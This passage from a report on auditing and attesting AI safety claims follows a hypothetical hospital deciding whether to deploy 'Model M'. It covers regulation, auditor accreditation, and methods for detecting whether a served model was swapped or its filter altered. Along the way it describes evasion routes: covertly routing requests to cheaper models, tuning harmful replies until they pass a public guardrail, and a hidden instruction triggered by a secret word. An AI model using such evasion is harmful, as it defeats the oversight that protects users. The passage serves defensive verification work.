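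The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, who would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend (AAL-1 for all leading models, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies). This conflict of interest matters less for the definitions of the levels, which readers can judge for themselves. The levels were written for leading models, and Model M, with only 8 billion weights, probably isn't one.

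### NIST's blind tests

NIST's programme of tests on hidden data is a small working example of the fourth arrangement. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (24 July 2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset, and model providers submit models.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests.

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
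| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking of variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

None of these tests measures resistance to attack or the quality of refusals. The programme started with results from a single example model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. The pace will depend on NIST's capacity and how many organisations take part.

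NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the submitting organisation, so a developer can't keep a poor score private. The leaderboard also shows the uncertainty of each score. But it identifies each model only by name, so the hospital couldn't tell whether NIST had tested the system in Model M's manifest. The road map provides for a leaderboard and reports, not for signed statements that software could check against a manifest. NIST adds in its *FAQs* that its reports don't endorse any product and that scores on these few tasks may not carry over to others.

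A hidden set of acceptable prompts would fit this format well, because NIST could send them once and count the refusals. An adaptive attack would be harder to include, because NIST would have to run attack software as well as hold the data.

The choice of score would matter too. A detection cost function usually adds up missed events (here, harmful compliance) and false alarms (over-refusal), with a weight for each. With equal weights, Model M would score 3 + 7 = 10 at the current filter threshold of 0.80 and 1.5 + 12 = 13.5 at the stricter threshold of 0.70, so the current threshold would score better because lower is better. If harmful compliance counted five times as much as over-refusal, the scores would be 22 and 19.5, and the stricter threshold would score better. A public body that published only the combined score would be choosing the weights for every buyer.

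### What the law asks for

California's SB-53 requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear.

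The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires independent evaluations, including after release, at least where the company can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

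The duties to supply a framework and arrange an outside evaluation require documents for people to read, not a digitally signed statement in a format that software can check. A developer could therefore fulfil both duties and still give the hospital nothing to compare with Model M's manifest.

The frameworks are also difficult to audit. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores describe written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has committed to.

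Many companies say in their safety frameworks only that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, and an auditor can hardly show that a company broke such a promise. Fines for breaking a framework could therefore encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague to reduce their legal risk. Regulators could avoid this by setting minimum commitments themselves.

Buyers can already require audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits at a stated level before they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. The hospital could put a similar condition in its own contract and ask for a signed statement from the evaluator that includes the manifest's hash.

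### Whether to accredit auditors

An accredited auditor is one whose competence a recognised body has confirmed. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also want an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

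The main argument for accreditation is that the hospital can't judge an evaluator's competence any better than it can judge Model M. The hospital can check for a credential, and an evaluator who could lose that credential has a reason to do careful work. Accreditation could also help train newcomers to a field that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, employs only a few hundred specialists full-time.

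They would also consider having lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. The signature would show who accepted responsibility, but a well-known auditor could still sign work done by an unnamed subcontractor.

One objection is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Most experts on leading models have worked with the companies that build them, and many own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit. They would also give a significant share of the oversight board's seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint board members. These rules deal mostly with money and national influence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*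 (2026) warns that an evaluator's political or ideological bias is harder to detect and contain than a financial interest.

Strict rules also shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors. If every former employee of an AI company had to wait years before joining an audit, few people might be left who understood the systems. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the report names those employees.

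Accreditation may also reward box-ticking. Standards bodies usually take years to revise their rules, while new attacks can appear within weeks, so an auditor could follow every rule and still miss the attack that criminals are using. Oversight doesn't guarantee good work either. The PCAOB put the share of audits with deficiencies at 40% in 2022. But we know that figure only because the PCAOB inspects audits, and no comparable figure exists for AI evaluations.

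Small developers would find audits harder to afford than large ones would. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored would cost at least $12 million in total, and the largest companies could easily afford their share. For a small developer, a $300,000 AAL-1 audit might exceed the entire safety testing budget, and some might abandon a product rather than pay for one. The required audit level should therefore depend on the risk.

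Auditors also worry about lawsuits. A developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, or victims might sue after an approved model caused harm. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where audits are needed most. A safe harbour law, which shields people from liability if they meet set conditions, could reduce this risk. But if it is too broad, it might leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for the harm. A sensible version would protect an auditor who followed the agreed method and missed a new attack on Model M, but not one who signed the report without reading any of the model's replies.

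An accredited auditor still has a conflict of interest, because it wants to be hired again. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The fund would stop a single developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator, but the forum's members are developers, so someone else should choose the evaluators.

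Insurers could also pay for evaluations, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they only have a reason to care about harms they cover, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any one way of paying evaluators. Until there is more evidence, the hospital should ask who chose Model M's evaluator and whether the developer had tried another evaluator first.

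## Checking an attestation against the model in service

Once the hospital has Model M's attestation, it has to decide whether the results are good enough for its patients. It also needs to know whether the model answering those patients is still the one the developer tested.

### The relying party's checklist

The hospital should start with the checks that take the least work, because a forged signature or the wrong manifest makes the rest pointless. It should also write down its pass marks before opening the report. For the results below, we assume that the developer logged every run and signed the report on 30 September 2026.

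| Step | What the hospital does | Result for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature and signer | Checks the signature against the account named in its contract, which a forger can't choose | Valid |
| 2. Log and date | Checks the log proof and timestamp, then looks for missing results and later withdrawals | Logged on 30 September, with an outcome for all three runs and no withdrawal |
| 3. Manifest | Compares the attested manifest's hash with the one in the developer's offer | Identical |
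| 4. Scope | Compares the tested users, languages and uses with its own | Adults who write in English; no Spanish and no specific test of advice on drug doses |
| 5. Samples and grader | Recomputes the rates from the public file and reads how the developer checked the grader | The rates are correct, but most of the harmful replies used to check the grader came from an older model |
| 6. Pass marks | Compares the upper end of each interval with its own limit | Harmful compliance 5.2% (limit 5%); over-refusal 9.6% (limit 10%) |
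| 7. Small rerun | Sends the 250 published acceptable prompts to the live service | 19 refusals, compared with 17 in the developer's test |

The rerun in step 7 can detect only large changes. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, two runs of the same model could easily differ by 11 refusals, so the hospital would have accepted any count from 6 to 28.

The hospital should also apply its limits to the topics it cares about most. Model M refused 20 of 125 acceptable questions about self-harm (16%), with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 23.4%. Even the lower end is above the hospital's 10% limit.

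The hospital decides not to offer Model M to patients yet. The model missed the limit for harmful compliance, refuses too many questions about self-harm, and hasn't been tested in Spanish or by an outsider. The hospital could waive the 0.2-point miss on harmful compliance, but that would mean changing its rule after seeing the result, which it wouldn't let the developer do.

It tells the developer that it will reconsider after an outside evaluator has tested 600 new goals. If the rate is still 3%, the upper end of the interval would be 4.7%. Adding 200 goals to the old 400 would take less testing, but a developer who can extend a test until it passes is more likely to get a bad model through.

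### Why the served model may differ

Step 3 compared two documents from the developer, so it shows only what the developer promised to serve. The served system can change even if the developer is honest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. The same year, bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.

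A provider can also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Outsiders can look for such changes in the model's outputs, its internal calculations or the hardware's records.

### Comparing outputs with a reference

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test for an auditor who has a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service, then uses the weights to calculate how surprising each reply is. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the claimed model gives it. Each reply gets the score

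*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(variance of the surprisal).

An honest provider may use a different temperature or a default system prompt, which tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that centres the scores on zero. Replies from another model still tend to stand out, so the auditor counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. For short replies from one model, the limit was 7 out of 200.

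Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest services that offered one of two open models. For each service, at most 6.9% of simulated audits raised a false alarm. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

The test did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long replies, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older release. Services that had compressed their weights to four bits also passed when replies were short. These misses fit the conclusion of Cai and colleagues, reported in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

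Repeated audits also need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. At the worst false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider with monthly audits would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Model M's manifest could help because it fixes the temperature and system prompt. The auditor wouldn't have to allow for a wide range of settings that an honest provider might use, which should make the test more sensitive.

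The hospital can't run this test because Model M's weights are secret, but it can watch for changes from an earlier baseline. Chauvin and colleagues do this with border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one of the two and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

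The hospital would find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. It would send five of these prompts 50 times each to set a baseline, then send the same five three times each at every later check. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year at the average price of the services in the study. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services, and one of these changes matched a replacement listed in the provider's public changelog.

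The method doesn't work on every service. The researchers found border inputs on only about three quarters of the 131 they searched. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that the method also can't identify the model that was there at the start. Model M's evaluator could solve this by recording the baseline during the safety test and giving it to the hospital privately. The baseline should be private because a developer that knew the border inputs could send those prompts to the old model and everything else to a new one.

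### Spot checks on the model's calculations

A zero-knowledge proof of every reply would be too slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small random part of the calculation instead. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each request:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values, using a Merkle tree.
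2. The customer picks a random path through the network, from one output value back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the values and weights needed to check that path, with proofs that they match the two commitments.
4. The customer recalculates each value on the path.

At each step of the path, the customer checks that

*aⱼ* = φ(Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢ*),

where *aⱼ* is the value being checked, the *aᵢ* are the values that feed into it, the *wᵢⱼ* are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. If the provider ran another model, its intermediate values won't fit these weights.

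On Llama-2-7B, which is about the size of Model M, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM, which proves the whole calculation, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The faster method sends more data, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The researchers showed that it can tell Llama-2-7B from its chat version, and three kinds of attempt to forge the intermediate values failed. But if a provider altered a single value in a layer of 4,096, checking one random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. The customer would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection against such cheating in language models as an open problem.

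Model M's developer would also have to reveal some weights and intermediate values with every check. The customer has to verify individual weights, so the single hash in the attestation isn't enough. The customer must also know the full text the model received, including the secret system prompt, because each path ends at the input. An auditor bound by a contract could therefore use this method more easily than the hospital could.

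### Hardware evidence that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to show that a provider applied a particular safety filter, or guardrail. The enclave measures a public program that contains the guardrail, then loads the provider's private agent. All messages to and from the agent pass through this program. With each reply, the customer can get a signed report that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the request and reply.

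The researchers altered the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply in 210 trials, and the customer's check rejected the result every time. Running in the enclave made replies and guardrail checks take 34% longer on average, and each signed report added another 98 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

The report can be genuine even when the reply is dangerous. In the tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so 46% would have passed with valid evidence that the guardrail had run. A dishonest provider can also test replies against the public guardrail until it finds harmful ones that pass. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their evidence should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

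In their experiments, the program also called Llama Guard through an outside company's API. The signed report showed that the program made the call, but the customer still had to trust that company to run the right model. *Attestable Audits* goes further with a serving step that ties each reply to the hash of the audited model.

The table applies the four methods to possible changes in Model M. Several entries are inferences from how the methods work, because nobody has tested them on such a system.

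| Change | Comparison with reference | Border inputs | Path check | Guardrail evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model answers every request | Usually detects it | Usually detects it | Detects it if the outputs differ enough | Misses it |
| A different model answers one request in ten | Usually detects it with 200 requests | Could easily miss it | Detects it only on a checked request | Misses it |
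| New system prompt | Sometimes detects it | Probably detects it | Detects it if the customer knows the attested prompt | Detects it only if the measured program includes the prompt |
| Higher input-filter threshold | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the measured program includes the threshold |

If the hospital buys Model M, it could check border inputs every day for almost nothing and pay an auditor to compare the served model with the real weights every few months. Neither check would reliably reveal a weaker filter, so the hospital should also resend its 250 acceptable prompts and a private set of harmful ones from time to time.

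### When to retest

There appear to be no generally accepted rules for when a safety attestation expires, so the signer should put its own in the signed statement. Model M's developer could use these:

| Event | What happens to the attestation | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or quantised weights | It doesn't cover the new system | Everything |
| New system prompt, chat template or sampling settings | It doesn't cover the new system | Attack success, over-refusal and a sample of the grader's verdicts |
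| New filter or threshold | It doesn't cover the new system | Stored messages and replies scored by the new filter, then a new adaptive attack |
| New tools or retrieval data | It doesn't cover the new system | Everything, plus attacks hidden in web pages or documents |
| Somebody publishes an attack that may work | Relying parties suspend use of the attack results | The new attack on 100 of the old goals |
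| 31 March 2027 | It expires | Everything, with new goals |

A filter change needs less work because the developer can reuse stored messages. A developer that raises the input filter's threshold can look up which of the 500 acceptable prompts would now pass and send only those to the model. The adaptive attack still has to run again, because each new wording depends on the previous reply.

If a newly published attack succeeded at the old 15% rate, it would succeed on about 15 of 100 goals. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 22 successes, so a higher count means the 15% figure understates what attackers can now do, and the developer should say so publicly.

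The fixed date covers changes that nobody notices. Six months is a judgement call, and a company whose model can send emails or move money should choose a shorter period.

### An edited system prompt

On 30 October 2026, a month after signing, Model M's developer responds to the hospital's complaint about self-harm. It adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to answer health workers' questions about suicide risk.

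In the new manifest, the hash of the system prompt changes from e0c6a2 to 41bd07, and the other nine rows stay the same. This changes the hash of the whole manifest, so the hospital's software finds that the September attestation doesn't cover the edited system. As in the tests by Su and colleagues, the manifest can't show whether the edit matters.

The edit matters here because an attacker could now pose as a nurse to get instructions for self-harm, and the new sentence might also make the model more trusting about other topics. The developer therefore has to measure attack success and over-refusal again. It should rerun the 400 old goals to see what the edit changed, then use new goals, including some in which the attacker claims to be a health worker, to measure the attack success rate it reports.

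The developer can keep much of its earlier work:

- The weights and their commitment haven't changed.
- The annotators' labels still apply, because they judged the prompts and not the replies.
- The grader's error rates probably still apply, but people should check them on about 100 new replies.
- The input filter's decisions on the same messages still apply, because it scores each message before the server adds the system prompt.

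Suppose the stored records show that the input filter caused 22 of the 35 refusals of acceptable prompts, including 14 of the 20 about self-harm. The edited prompt can't prevent any of these 22 refusals. While the filter stays the same, over-refusal on self-harm can't fall below 14 of 125 (11.2%), which still exceeds the hospital's limit. The developer should therefore fix the filter before it pays for a new test.

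If the developer had only corrected a spelling mistake, a full retest would be excessive. An auditor could read the two versions of the prompt and repeat the old test, with a tolerance set in advance. If the result fell within it, the auditor could sign a short statement linking the new manifest to the September results. Reading the change is essential, because a repeated test would miss an instruction that takes effect only when someone enters a secret word.

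### Withdrawing or replacing an attestation

The developer can't delete the September attestation from the log and shouldn't want to, because some customers may still use the August version and others may need to show what they relied on when making a decision. Instead, the developer adds a signed statement that contains the hash of the old attestation, the date, the reason and the hash of any replacement.

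The statement should distinguish replacement from withdrawal. A new attestation for an edited system replaces the old one for that system, but the September results are still true of the August version. If an auditor finds that the grader missed ten successes, the developer should withdraw the September results for everyone.

A saved copy of a withdrawn attestation will still pass its signature check. Its log proof will also still be valid, because the proof shows only that the attestation is in the log. The hospital therefore has to search for later statements by the same signer, or pay a monitoring service to do so. Its contract should also require the developer to notify it directly of any withdrawal.

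The arrangement is stronger if the developer signs a statement every week that the attestation is still in force. If the statement doesn't arrive, the hospital stops relying on the attestation until it knows why. To hide a withdrawal, the developer would then have to sign a false statement instead of staying silent.

An outside evaluator should be able to withdraw its own statement without the developer's permission. Otherwise, a developer could keep using a result that the evaluator no longer believes.

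In *Refusal Transparency*, Sabey (2026) proposes a way to link records of repeated tests. Each test run has a seed, a number that determines details such as the identifiers used. The issuer can derive this seed from the hash of the previous record, so a missing or replaced record breaks the chain. Failed tests stay in the published record, and Sabey recommends entering each record in a transparency log.

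The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft about systems that control what AI agents may do. A checker can see whether such a system's records contain a forbidden action, but a harmful chat reply is harder to recognise and needs a grader. In the current version, the operator also attests to its own tests, and the record doesn't identify which build the operator tested.

### Signed logs of refusals in service

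A test covers a few weeks, but a provider could record every refusal for as long as the service runs. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for such records. To show why they are needed, it cites an incident in January 2026 in which Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working.

Under the proposal, the provider signs an ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins. It then signs one outcome: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a completed reply or ERROR for a technical failure. An auditor checks that

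number of ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

and that each outcome belongs to a different attempt. If Model M's log had 10,000 attempts, 180 refusals, 9,790 replies and 20 errors, the auditor would ask about the missing ten.

This check can't reveal requests that the provider never logged, as Kamimura acknowledges. The hospital could partly fill that gap by hashing its own messages and looking for matching ATTEMPT records, but it couldn't do this for other customers' messages.

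The log would also be of little use for judging refusal quality. It stores a hash of each prompt instead of the text, so an auditor can't tell whether the 180 refusals were justified or whether any of the 9,790 replies were harmful. It also has no separate category for safe completions. The hospital could still watch for sudden changes, because an overnight jump in its refusal rate from 1.8% to 4% would suggest that somebody had changed a filter or a prompt.

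Hashing doesn't fully protect privacy either, because anyone with access to the log could test guesses about what people had asked. Kamimura suggests access controls and limits on how long providers keep the records. For a hospital, including a secret random number in each hash, as in the commitment to Model M's weights, would be safer, as long as the patient's software or an auditor could get the number when needed.

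The proposal's fourth revision, dated 24 October 2026, is still an individual draft. It has no known outside implementations, and no court, regulator or auditor has accepted evidence in this format. For now, a provider could use the proposal to keep better records for investigating incidents, but would still need regular tests to check whether its model refuses the right requests.
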